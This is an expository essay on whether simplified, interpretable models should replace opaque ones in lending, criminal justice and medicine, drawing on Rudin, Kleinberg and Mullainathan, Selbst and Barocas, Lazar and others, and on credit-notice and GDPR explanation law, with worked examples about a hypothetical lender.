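Anyone who reads an overview of a complex model still has to guess how the model will treat a new case. If a lender used a simplified model, a reader could work out the answer herself. But simplifying might make the model somewhat less accurate, and perhaps less fair.

### How developers simplify a model

Developers have several ways to keep a model simple, and often combine them:

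- They can use fewer features, which are the facts a model takes as inputs. The lender might keep five of the sixty facts it collects.
- They can train a short rule list, which a reader follows from the top until a rule applies. For example: refuse anyone with three missed payments; otherwise, refuse anyone whose debts exceed a year's income; otherwise, approve.
- They can train a shallow decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question. A tree that asks at most three yes-or-no questions sorts applicants into at most eight groups.
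- They can use a point score with small whole numbers, like a credit scorecard.
- They can require the score to move in only one direction as a feature rises.

One-way constraints can keep a model from learning flukes in its data. If only eight past borrowers had four missed payments and all of them happened to repay, an unconstrained model might rate four missed payments as safer than three. A rule that more missed payments can never lower the predicted risk makes this impossible, although the rest of the model may still be too complex to follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a spectrum from such lightly constrained models to ones that people can fully understand.

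To decide how small a model should be, developers can put a price on size. Rudin's formula is to choose the model that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × size.

For a rule list, size is the number of rules, and λ is the extra error the developers would accept to remove one rule. Here is how the lender might choose with λ = 0.01, using invented error rates.

| Rules | Errors | Errors + 0.01 × rules |
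|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 13.0% |
| 12 | 8.0% | 20.0% |

The lender would choose three rules because a fourth would reduce errors by only half a percentage point. It would accept 1.5 more errors per 100 borrowers than with the twelve-rule list.

Finding the best three rules is hard because the number of possible lists grows very quickly. There are more than nine billion ways to choose five conditions from 100 and put them in order. Older methods add one condition at a time and never revisit a poor early choice, so they may use 200 conditions where five would do as well. A newer program, CORELS, uses mathematical shortcuts to discard huge numbers of lists that cannot be the best. Rudin reports that it found the best list for the Broward County data from the COMPAS dispute in under a minute.

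Even a model that is a tree or a list can be hard to follow. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* proposes a strict test called simulatability, which requires that a person be able to work through every calculation from the inputs in a reasonable time. A deep tree or a formula with hundreds of terms could fail that test more badly than a small neural network. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to run models by hand and to work out how a changed input would alter the result. Their answers were less accurate when a model needed more operations.

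### Rudin's case for simplified models

Rudin argues that a simplified model is its own explanation. If the lender's scorecard deducts 40 points for two missed payments, a refused applicant who hears this learns part of the real calculation. A post hoc explanation only imitates the calculation. If it agrees with the complex model in 90% of cases, an applicant can't tell whether hers is among the 10% it gets wrong.

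An imitation can match every prediction of the original model and still give the wrong reason for them. A model might predict arrests from age and criminal record alone. Because both are correlated with race in the data, an imitation that used race could match many of the model's predictions and wrongly attribute a defendant's high-risk score to his being Black. Rudin thinks ProPublica's reporters made this mistake with COMPAS when they fitted a formula that included race to its scores and took the result as a sign that COMPAS itself depended on race. Their comparison of error rates, described earlier, does not rely on that formula.

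Simplifying a model also makes mistakes in its inputs easier to find. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error on their forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73). With three entries, only about 3% will, and a defendant could check all three herself.

Readers can also see what a simple model leaves out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge reading a point score would see that it had no line for the current crime.

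Some faults come from the training data. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk, probably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it might have denied patients with asthma the treatment that had kept earlier ones alive. A doctor who saw a scorecard deduct risk points for asthma would probably object at once.

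These advantages would matter much less if simplified models made many more mistakes. Rudin says they usually do not when the data are structured, meaning that they consist of meaningful facts such as age or income. Her best-known example is the list that CORELS produced for Broward County:

- if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years;
- otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest;
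- otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this rule list and COMPAS had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. Anyone who reads the list can see that it flags a 19-year-old man with no record, but being readable does not make that rule justified.

Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS from surveys without standard machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could understand it if the developer published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret score is not always better than a public one, but it does not test three rules against the best complex model. Rudin also cites recidivism studies that did compare simple and complex machine-learning methods and found roughly equal accuracy.

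In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a complex model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each feature, and won one of the prizes. Rudin reports that simple and complex models performed equally well on FICO's data.

Simplicity can improve accuracy, because developers who understand their results can correct the data and try again. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. The methods the team tried on the same data differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results improved performance more, because it exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how the data was collected.

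Rudin concedes that simplified models take more work and expertise to build, and that companies that charge for predictions would struggle to sell a model that fits on an index card. She writes that she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a completely opaque model. But most of the problems she lists come from health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, and involve settings where structured data are common.

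Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, share her distrust of post hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold", but expect a greater loss of accuracy than she does from using interpretable models instead. They argue that an interpretable model will sometimes be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere, and that it is better to admit this. For a lender with 10,000 applicants, each percentage point of accuracy lost means 100 more wrong decisions.

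Rudin considers two rules that governments could adopt. The stricter rule would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker rule would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, because it makes developers try a simple model without assuming that it will do well. The reported accuracy would also be a useful addition to a model card.

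### Why a simple model may be among the best

Many different models can be almost equally accurate on the same data. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

Suppose the lender tests two models on 5,000 loans. The models disagree on 300 loans, of which the first model gets about 160 right and the second about 140. The first is more accurate by 0.4 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 1.1 points. The lender cannot tell which model is more accurate, although its choice would change the outcome for 6% of applicants.

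Rudin reasons that if many models fit the data about equally well and differ widely in their predictions, at least one of them is probably simple. She presents this as a theory about why accurate simple models turn up in so many fields. It does not guarantee that one exists for any particular problem.

Noise in the outcomes makes it more likely that a simple model will be about as accurate as a complex one. Two borrowers with identical files may have different outcomes because one of them loses her job, and no model could learn the difference from the files. A flexible model tends to learn such accidents as patterns, so it does worse on new borrowers, and developers who notice this choose a simpler kind of model. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise*, showed that through this process, noisier data lead to a larger share of near-best models among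 those the developers consider. This helps explain why simple models do well in lending and criminal justice, where chance has a large effect on outcomes. Recognising a cat in a photograph is different because people agree almost perfectly on the answer and a single pixel means very little.

Developers can also search for simple models directly. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, search thoroughly for the questions near the top of a decision tree and use a quick method near the bottom. This is orders of magnitude faster than finding the best tree, with a negligible loss in performance. The method can also produce a set of near-best trees, from which the lender could choose one that its loan officers find sensible. If every small tree were much less accurate than the lender's neural network, the lender would have a good reason to keep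 the network.

### Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem

Kleinberg and Mullainathan, two of the researchers who proved that a risk score generally cannot satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute, have also proved a result about simplicity. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) considers an institution that ranks applicants from an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group D, then admits them from the top. Each applicant has a true value, such as how well she would do at a college. A simplified score sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average value. The institution forms each cell by fixing some features and ignoring the others, as happens when it drops a feature or uses a decision tree.

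The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- an applicant's true value depends on her features and not on her group;
- the higher the value, the more members of A there are for each member of D;
- both groups include people with every combination of features;
- at least one cell mixes people of different values;
- the averages of different sets of applicants do not coincide by accident.

The second assumption is the most demanding. In symbols, if applicants with features *x* have a higher value than those with features *x*′, then

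A(*x*)/D(*x*) > A(*x*′)/D(*x*′),

where A(*x*) and D(*x*) are the shares of all applicants who have features *x* and belong to each group.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan measure efficiency by the average value of the people admitted and equity by the share who belong to group D. They first prove that every simplified score can be replaced by one that does at least as well on both measures at every admission rate, and better on both at some rate. They also prove that if an institution adds group membership to a simplified score that ignored it, the people admitted will have a higher average value but fewer will belong to D. An institution that ranked applicants by their true values would gain nothing from knowing their groups.

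They illustrate the problem with a college that stops reading essays. The following numbers are invented to fit that example. Groups A and D each have 100 applicants. An applicant with a strong essay has a value of 1.0, and one with a weak essay has a value of 0.6. Sixty applicants in A have strong essays, but only 20 in D do. Without essays, all 200 applicants fall into one cell with an average value of (80 × 1.0 + 120 × 0.6)/200 = 0.76. The college has 100 places and chooses at random among applicants with equal scores.

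| How the college ranks applicants | Average value of those admitted | D's share | Uses group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores essays | 0.76 | 50% | No |
| D's strong essays first, then everyone else | 0.79 | 56% | Yes |
| The same, with A's weak essays last | 0.82 | 66% | Yes |
| Ignores essays, but puts A first | 0.84 | 0% | Yes |
| By true value | 0.92 | 33% | No |

The second row shows the improvement described in the first result. The college admits D's 20 strong applicants, then fills the other 80 places from the remaining 180 people, whose average value is about 0.733. The average for all 100 admitted is (20 × 1.0 + 80 × 0.733)/100 ≈ 0.79. About 36 of the 80 places go to members of D, for a total of about 56. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof uses the same step for a score with a single cell. For other scores, it sometimes moves low-value members of A down instead, as in the third row.

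The fourth row illustrates the other result. Without essays, the average value is 0.84 in group A and 0.68 in group D. This gives a college that cares only about value a reason to admit group A first, which it would not have if it read the essays.

Both improvements in the table depend on group membership, so the theorem is a weaker argument against simple models than it sounds. The college ranks a strong applicant from D above an equally strong one from A. An institution could not use this ranking where the law forbids treating people differently by group, as it often does for race in lending. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that institutions may and do take some kinds of disadvantage into account, such as coming from a poor area. They also think lawmakers should know the downsides of forbidding the use of group membership before they do so.

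A lender that gives up a simple model would more likely switch to the most accurate one it could build, the case in the last row. Ranking by true value gives D 20 of the first 80 places and 33 of all 100, compared with 50 when the college ignores essays. Even if the college broke every tie in D's favour, D would get only 40. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example of their own in which the simple rule admits a larger share of D than ranking by true value does. Their theorem therefore does not show that replacing a simple model with a more accurate one would help the disadvantaged group as a whole.

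Dropping the essays harms some members of D. The 20 with strong essays would all get in if the college read the essays, but only half get in if it doesn't. The 80 with weak essays gain, because their chance of admission rises from 17% to 50%. Whether this is fair depends on whose interests should count for more, which the theorem does not address.

The second result is a more practical warning. Some places have barred employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr in which racial gaps in employers' replies grew after such policies began. Employers who could no longer see the records may have relied on race instead.

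Group membership can even predict who qualifies better than a relevant fact does. Suppose applicants qualify if they have at least two of three strengths, and each strength occurs independently with a 90% chance for members of group A and a 10% chance for members of group D. The groups are equal in size, and the institution will admit half of all applicants. If it can consider only one strength, 91% of those it admits will qualify, compared with 97% if it considers only the group, even though the group has no effect on whether anyone qualifies. A developer who picked the single most useful feature for a very small model would therefore pick the group or a proxy for it, such as a postcode.

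The theorem does not cover formulas that add up weighted features, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether similar results hold for ordinary scorecards. It also requires more than a higher average value for A than for D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct an example where A's average is higher, but a simple score cannot be improved in this way and using group membership helps D.

### Whether people use simple models better

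Much of the case for simplified models rests on the idea that people will use a model more wisely if they can see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. They all saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

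People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average if they had used the model's predictions unchanged.

The researchers also included apartments that the model overpriced, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, far more than they would be worth to someone living there alone. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected this apartment's price less than people who could not. The researchers found the same in a second experiment, in which they divided prices by ten to match the rest of the country.

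Two later experiments suggest that the numbers in the formula probably distracted people from the apartment itself. When participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, a visible formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the last experiment, some participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the difference again disappeared. Consistent with this explanation, people who saw the eight-feature formula in the first two experiments were the worst at predicting the model's output and estimating prices.

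These results do not undermine Rudin's claim that faults are easier to find in a simple model. The researchers chose the odd apartments by reading the formula and noticing how heavily it weighted bathrooms. Studying a model before anyone uses it is a different task from catching its mistakes one case at a time. The lender could have experts examine its scorecard in advance, then show loan officers a warning when an application looks unusual. The participants were also members of the public working with one kind of formula, so loan officers with a short rule list might do better.

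### Accuracy and understanding in public policy

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared simple and complex models on two public-policy problems. One was to predict which Portuguese students would fail their final year of secondary school, so that the school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which ones to inspect. The researchers assumed that officials could act on only a quarter of the students or houses, so they also measured how often a model was right about the ones it ranked highest.

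| Best result | Complex models | Simplified models |
|---|---|---|
| Students: all predictions correct | 89% | 88% |
| Students: correct in the top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses: all predictions correct | 89% | 88% |
| Houses: correct in the top quarter | 85% | 78% |

Three of the four comparisons support Rudin, but the fourth shows that the choice of measure matters. If assessors inspected 1,000 of the highest-ranked houses, about 70 more would belong in that group under the complex model than under the simpler one. An agency that looked only at overall accuracy would miss this difference. The researchers also counted any linear formula as interpretable, including those using data with 20 or 33 features, which few people could follow in their heads.

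They then tested how well 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property understood the models. Every participant saw an overview that covered the system's purpose, inputs and outputs, and how much each feature mattered. For a simplified model, people also saw its formula or a diagram of its tree. For a complex model, they saw either the overview alone or the overview and a post hoc explanation of the individual prediction. Each person then predicted the model's output for one student or house and named the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

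Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between simple and complex models on either task, and participants rated the simple models as more confusing. Many who saw a tree assumed the feature at the top mattered most, contrary to the overview. Participants with the formula or the tree could in theory have worked out every prediction correctly, so most mistakes must have come from misreading it or not trying.

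This is encouraging for system overviews, because people with only an overview of a complex model did about as well as people who saw all of a simple one. But the study had only about 160 answers for each type of model in each field, so it could easily have missed a difference of less than about 15 percentage points. The second task was also ambiguous, since people saw one student's record but had to answer about the model in general. For houses, the complex model people saw got 78%, the same as the decision tree, and was a different type from the one that got 85%.

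### Where simplification is an option

Nobody can currently replace a general-purpose language model with a short list of rules. A credit model produces one number from a fixed set of facts, whereas a language model has to respond to almost any text with text of its own. Even GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. A person doing one multiplication per second would need more than 5,000 years to calculate a single token. Users of these models therefore have to rely on tests, data descriptions and overviews, along with whatever post hoc explanations researchers can produce.

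An organisation can still choose not to use a language model for a particular decision. The lender could train a scorecard to judge loan applications instead. It could also use the language model for a smaller job, such as copying income figures from scanned payslips into a form, and use a scorecard for the decision. Staff could then check each figure against the payslip and recalculate the score without needing to know how the language model had extracted the figures.

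Rudin describes neural networks for images that are partly transparent because they compare parts of a photograph with typical examples from the training data. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of other clay-colored sparrows. The network actually uses these comparisons to classify the image, and Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. But a person still cannot follow how the network measures resemblance, so it is much less transparent than a scorecard.

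Simplified models work best where an organisation makes the same kind of decision many times from a few meaningful facts, and where chance affects the outcome. Lending fits this description well, and FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted features, partly because people can interpret the result. The lender could train a scorecard and a neural network on the same loans and test both on more recent loans. It should compare them for each group and type of employment as well as overall, because a scorecard that ignored employment might nearly match the network overall but do worse for the self-employed borrowers in group B.

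## Whether these methods can replace a model people can follow

Suppose the lender runs that comparison and the neural network performs better. The lender would like to keep the network and offer people audits, a data description and a system overview instead of a scorecard. Several lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have made arguments that seem to support this, though not all of them would accept the lender's conclusion.

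### Readable rules that make no sense

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate two complaints that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous and entangled for anyone to follow. It is nonintuitive if people can follow a rule but cannot see why it should work. They discuss a study which found that employees stayed longer in their jobs if they had installed a web browser that did not come with their computers. An employer could turn this into a one-line hiring rule that anyone could apply, but reading the rule would not reveal whether it reflected something about good employees or a coincidence.

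Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law mostly wants explanations so that someone can judge whether a decision has an acceptable basis.
2. Reading a model's rules shows what the rules are, but people rely on intuition to work out why they exist and whether they are justified.
3. Intuition works for rules that are plainly sensible or plainly wrong. It works badly for strange ones, and machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns that nobody expected.
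4. The developers' aims, constraints and choices help explain why a model has its rules, and they do not show up in the model.
5. People who want to judge a model therefore need a record of how and why its developers built it.

People can also accept intuitive explanations too easily. One well-known model distinguished wolves from huskies mainly by whether there was snow in the background of the photograph. The mistake seems easy to explain, since wolves tend to live in snowy places, but people would probably have been just as convinced by an explanation that linked huskies to snow. Selbst and Barocas admit that they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow until they looked it up.

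They use credit scoring to illustrate the fourth step. A lender that wants few defaults will train its model to predict default, while one that wants the highest profit may predict profit per applicant. Lenders can also use the same prediction in different ways, and someone reading the model would not see how it is used. One lender might refuse everyone whose chance of default is above 50%, while a credit union that knows its members might ask staff to decide all cases between 40% and 60%. A predatory lender could even use an ordinary prediction of default to find people with few alternatives and charge them more than their risk warrants.

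Selbst and Barocas then imagine a lawsuit. A lender's model uses social media data that reliably predict default but have no obvious connection with it. Journalists discover that the model disadvantages Black applicants, and some rejected applicants sue. Their lawyer asks the lead engineer why the data matter. If the law accepted only intuitive reasons, the engineer could answer only that the data predict default, and the lender would lose. With design records, she might show that her team had tested the model with and without the data, and that including them reduced the racial gap. Selbst and Barocas do not think this would automatically justify the model, but they want the court to consider it.

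In an invented example, the lender's model uses unintuitive data to approve its 4,800 applicants in group A and 900 in group B, while the best version without those data would approve 4,960 and 740. Both versions approve 5,700 people, but a ban on unintuitive data would lower the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.60, and 160 fewer members of group B would get a loan.

This argument strongly supports keeping design records but does little to justify keeping the neural network, because the lender could write the same records about a scorecard. Selbst and Barocas call documents a complement to understanding the model rather than a replacement for it. They regard making models understandable as a necessary step, and accept that some models will be hard to judge even with full records.

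Readers of records also have to trust the people who write them. An engineer who knows that a court may read her notes has a reason to leave out alternatives that would embarrass her employer. Readers of an audit have to trust the auditor too, whereas a borrower with a scorecard can check her own total. Selbst and Barocas suggest two ways to open records to challenge. The law could require a statement like an environmental impact statement, which would describe the options that developers rejected and be open to public comment in draft. Or companies could keep their records private until someone sues, when the other side could demand the documents and question the engineers.

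### Responsibility for the choice to use a system

Kroll comes closer to saying that nobody needs to follow the model. He argues that people are responsible for deciding, before they use a system, that it is good enough for its purpose, and for the choices behind that decision. He does not attach responsibility to the system's technical workings. A reviewer could therefore hold the lender to account by asking the questions Kroll recommends about design and testing, even if she could not trace a single score through the network. If the lender had no good answers, Kroll would not blame complexity. He calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice, and points out that doctors must meet a standard of care even though they cannot foresee every outcome either.

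He also rejects an individual right to explanation as a remedy for opacity. Such a right doesn't address unfairness between groups, and a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation. People tend to believe answers from machines, so the explanation may make the mistake harder to notice.

The refused applicant has a strong reply. A lender can choose its purpose well, test its model carefully and still make a mistake about her. Suppose auditors check a random sample of 430 of the 4,300 refusals and find four in which a clerical error changed the result. They can estimate that there were about 40 such mistakes in all, and the lender can correct the four they found. If her case was not in the sample, she learns only that it has about a 1% chance of containing a mistake, not whether she is one of the 36 or so people refused because of an undiscovered error.

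To find out, someone has to examine her case, but they may not need to look inside the model. Kroll wants owners to build systems that can reproduce their past outputs. The lender's staff could then compare her record with her documents, correct any error and score her again.

If her record was correct, she may still object to the rule. Perhaps her missed payments all date from one stay in hospital, and she thinks the lender should treat them differently. To argue that, she needs to know how the model uses missed payments. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed telling people the smallest change that would have reversed a decision, but they concede, according to Selbst and Barocas, that contesting a decision probably requires knowing the logic behind it.

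### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine offers the strongest precedent for relying on test results alone. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century without being certain why it works. They have sometimes relied on theories that proved wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue made recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed otherwise.

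In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used this history to defend opaque medical AI. He argued that doctors often know less about causes than they suppose, that trials can show that something works when nobody knows why, and that patients care more about whether it works than why. He concluded that doctors should not prefer a simpler but less accurate model unless they have good evidence of some compensating benefit. Without such evidence, he called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2022) that a blanket preference for accuracy could be lethal too.

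They mainly argue that a diagnosis helps a patient only if her doctor acts on it. Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand. Research on "algorithmic aversion" has found that people often reject an algorithm's advice even when it would improve their results, especially if they are experts, have seen it make a mistake or find it opaque.

Suppose doctors working alone diagnose 80% of cases correctly. An opaque model is right in 95% of cases, but doctors accept its answer only half the time, more or less at random. Their patients would get the right diagnosis in 87.5% of cases. If a readable model were right in 92% of cases and doctors accepted its answer 90% of the time, their patients would get the right diagnosis in 90.8% of cases.

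Whether doctors behave like this is a factual question. In the experiments on apartment prices described earlier, people did not follow a readable model's predictions more closely than an opaque model's. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard agree that opaque systems could greatly benefit medicine. They show that testing the model alone is not enough, and that someone has to measure what happens to patients when doctors use it. But London could accept this demand for better tests. If patients did better with the opaque model in a good trial, this objection to it would be much weaker.

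A good average is less reassuring for unusual patients because it can hide failures in a small group, as the lender's 92% accuracy did. Testers could discover that a model fails patients with a rare blood disorder if they thought to check its results for those patients separately. A doctor reading a scorecard might see at once that it doesn't account for the disorder.

Lazar (2022) writes in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that London's argument may also apply only to fields like medicine. Researchers can test medical systems in trials, patients in a good health service have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the same outcome. Many other organisations that use AI to make decisions about people lack all three advantages.

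A lender can check its predictions about the people it lent money to, but not about those it refused. A refused applicant wants a loan while the lender wants a profit, so she has less reason to trust the lender than a patient has to trust her doctor. Members of the public also seem to see health care differently. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite a study of citizens' juries in which people were less likely to value explanations over accuracy in health care than in other settings.

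Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the answer depends on whether the particular decision needs explaining. A weather forecast without reasons harms nobody, but someone refused a loan deserves reasons, so he thinks opaque machine learning should not make that decision. He adds that an explanation is useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and that if they know this, programmers can write the rules by hand. This last step goes too far, because a lender might be certain that debts, income and missed payments are acceptable considerations but still need data on past loans to learn how much weight each deserves. A scorecard trained on that data is a product of machine learning, and people can see the reasons for its decisions.

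### Adding approximate explanations

The lender could also keep its network and give an approximate explanation for each refusal. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (*Hastings Center Report*, 2025) that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. They cite a study in which radiologists worked with AI to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Radiologists working with the AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the images highlighted the areas that had influenced the model than when they had no such explanation. The highlights helped them accept the model's correct answers and overrule its wrong ones.

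Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring recommend supplementing these explanations with what Theunissen and Browning call institutional explanations, which cover the design decisions behind a system, its developers' efforts to avoid bias and their work with the people who will use it. They would also tell doctors about the system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses. In effect, a doctor would receive a system overview, a data description and test results along with an approximate reason for each output.

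Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring acknowledge much contrary evidence. In one study, explanations without real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones. In another, explanation methods gave reassuring accounts of untrained models. People working with AI have sometimes done worse with explanations than without them. They reply that human experts also give biased and overconfident explanations, and that developers can reduce the risk, for instance by making users record their own judgement before they see the system's.

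This reply helps doctors more than refused applicants. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring themselves describe a manager who rejects a proposal because it might affect his own role, but says there is no money for it. Lack of money may be a good reason, but finding the money would not change his mind. An approximate explanation could mislead an applicant in the same way. If it listed her debts as the reason when the lender had refused her because of her short credit history, she might pay off the debts and be refused again.

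The lender can guard against this by checking a reason before giving it. Staff could reduce the debts in a copy of her record, leave everything else unchanged and run the actual model again. If the model now approves her, they have a true answer for her rather than an approximation. But Selbst and Barocas warn that people tend to treat the reasons for one decision as a general rule, and a complex model might respond quite differently to a similar applicant.

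### What people with power owe the public

Lazar is concerned with what people who hold power owe to everyone else, more than with what would help a patient or borrower. His premise is that power over others is generally acceptable only if it follows rules and the community has authorised it. A community cannot enforce its rules or withdraw its permission if it cannot know how the powerful make their decisions. He concludes that the powerful must be able to explain those decisions to any reasonably competent citizen.

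To show why authority depends on publicity, Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random, tells only the people it picked and keeps no record. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, the passer-by cannot tell her from an impostor. Lazar thinks the town has given her no authority.

This argument supports general explanations, because a community can often judge a whole system without an explanation of every decision. Lazar's example is Robodebt, an automated Australian system that sent thousands of notices demanding repayment of welfare benefits. It calculated debts by averaging people's incomes, a rule that he says it should not have used. Once the public knew about the rule, people could object to all the debts calculated with it.

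An overview could cover much of what Lazar wants citizens to know, including which rules a system applies and who authorised them. A data description could show what evidence the system learned from. Auditors could test whether the system treats like cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a decision. But Lazar also wants decisions to rest on the right reasons, so wants developers, where possible, to build models in which people can identify how much each factor contributed. An ordinary overview of an opaque model would not meet that demand.

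Lazar's argument is also weaker against a private lender than against a government. He applies it most strictly to public bodies and to companies that govern on the public's behalf, such as online platforms that enforce copyright law. Other companies exercise power only with the public's permission. They must be able to show that they have it, but he leaves open whether they must meet the same procedural standards.

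### Legal duties and the illusion of a remedy

American credit law requires lenders to give reasons for individual decisions. As Selbst and Barocas described the rules in 2018, a lender that refused credit had to state specific reasons and could not simply say that the applicant's score was too low. An official form listed possible reasons, such as length of employment or too little income for the amount requested. The lender did not have to explain how or why a factor had counted against the applicant. Regulators thought that giving more than four reasons was unlikely to help.

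The lender could not satisfy this duty with an audit, a data description or an overview, because none of them gives the reasons for its decision on a particular applicant. It could read those reasons off a scorecard. With a neural network it would need a post hoc explanation, and the law required the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender had used.

Even accurate reasons can mislead. Selbst and Barocas take an example from Winnie Taylor, who wrote about these rules soon after Congress passed them in 1974. One real scoring system gave applicants 39 points for living at their address for less than six months, 30 for between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 for roughly the next two years. They could not get back to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. If a lender told someone with 30 points that her length of residence had counted against her,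 she would probably decide not to move, and a year later she would have 27. The lender could have prevented this by requiring that the score never fall as time at an address increased.

Congress also hoped that the notices would discourage discrimination. They can expose a lender that openly uses a forbidden reason, but because each notice covers only one refusal, they cannot reveal a gap between groups.

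European law requires more information about the system. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. Selbst and Barocas interpret this as a description of the rules full enough for people to use their legal rights. An overview could meet part of this duty if it explained how the model weighs the facts, as well as its purpose and accuracy. In its February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the EU Court of Justice dealt with the procedure and principles actually applied. By that measure, an overview would at least have to describe the model version and cut-off the lender used for this applicant.

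The right has gaps. Edwards and Veale point out that the regulation's main provisions on automated decisions cover only those made solely by machine and with legal or similarly significant effects. The applicant might therefore have no claim if an employee had reviewed her case before the lender refused her. Companies may also be able to withhold trade secrets.

General documents fit another part of the regulation much better. It requires organisations to assess the impact of data processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and Selbst and Barocas consider these assessments a promising place to record design choices. Officials encourage organisations to publish summaries, but the assessments themselves are normally private, so a regulator could learn a good deal from one that the applicant never sees.

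Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information and mistake it for a remedy. They say the history of finance and credit shows that transparency rights do not necessarily bring justice, and they compare the danger with the meaningless consent people give to uses of their data. The law gives these rights to individuals, but harm often comes from how a system classifies groups. Selbst and Barocas add that advice on how to get a better result next time takes the rule for granted and shifts responsibility from the people who designed it to the people it affects.

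Edwards and Veale would rather help regulators and campaign groups examine whole systems. That is a better way to find bias, but it can create the same illusion. New York's hiring law makes employers publish impact ratios but sets no minimum, so a rejected candidate may learn of a large gap and gain no new way to challenge it.

### What the refused applicant needs

No single method serves all four needs the refused applicant may have: to overturn her refusal, to find out whether the lender disadvantages her group, to question what the model is for, and to know that someone checked it before the lender used it.

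| Need | What serves it | What fails | What works in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting one decision | Her record and the reasons for her result | An audit, data description or overview alone | True reasons, a corrected record, a new score and a reviewer who can reverse the refusal |
| Finding group bias | An audit of decisions about many applicants | Letters explaining individual refusals | An audit to measure the gap, a data description to suggest causes, and design records to show the alternatives |
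| Judging the purpose | An overview that records the lender's aims and choices | Accuracy figures and individual reasons | An overview, with an audit of how staff use the scores |
| Checking safety before release | Tests on cases the model has not seen | Descriptions without test results | A data description to guide the tests, independent testers, and expert review of the model if people can read it |

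A scorecard's advantage is clearest in the first row, because the applicant could work out for herself whether correcting a wrong entry would get her the loan. With the network, she would have to ask the lender to correct the entry and rerun the model, and trust the lender to do so honestly. In either case, she needs someone with the authority to change the decision as well as an explanation.

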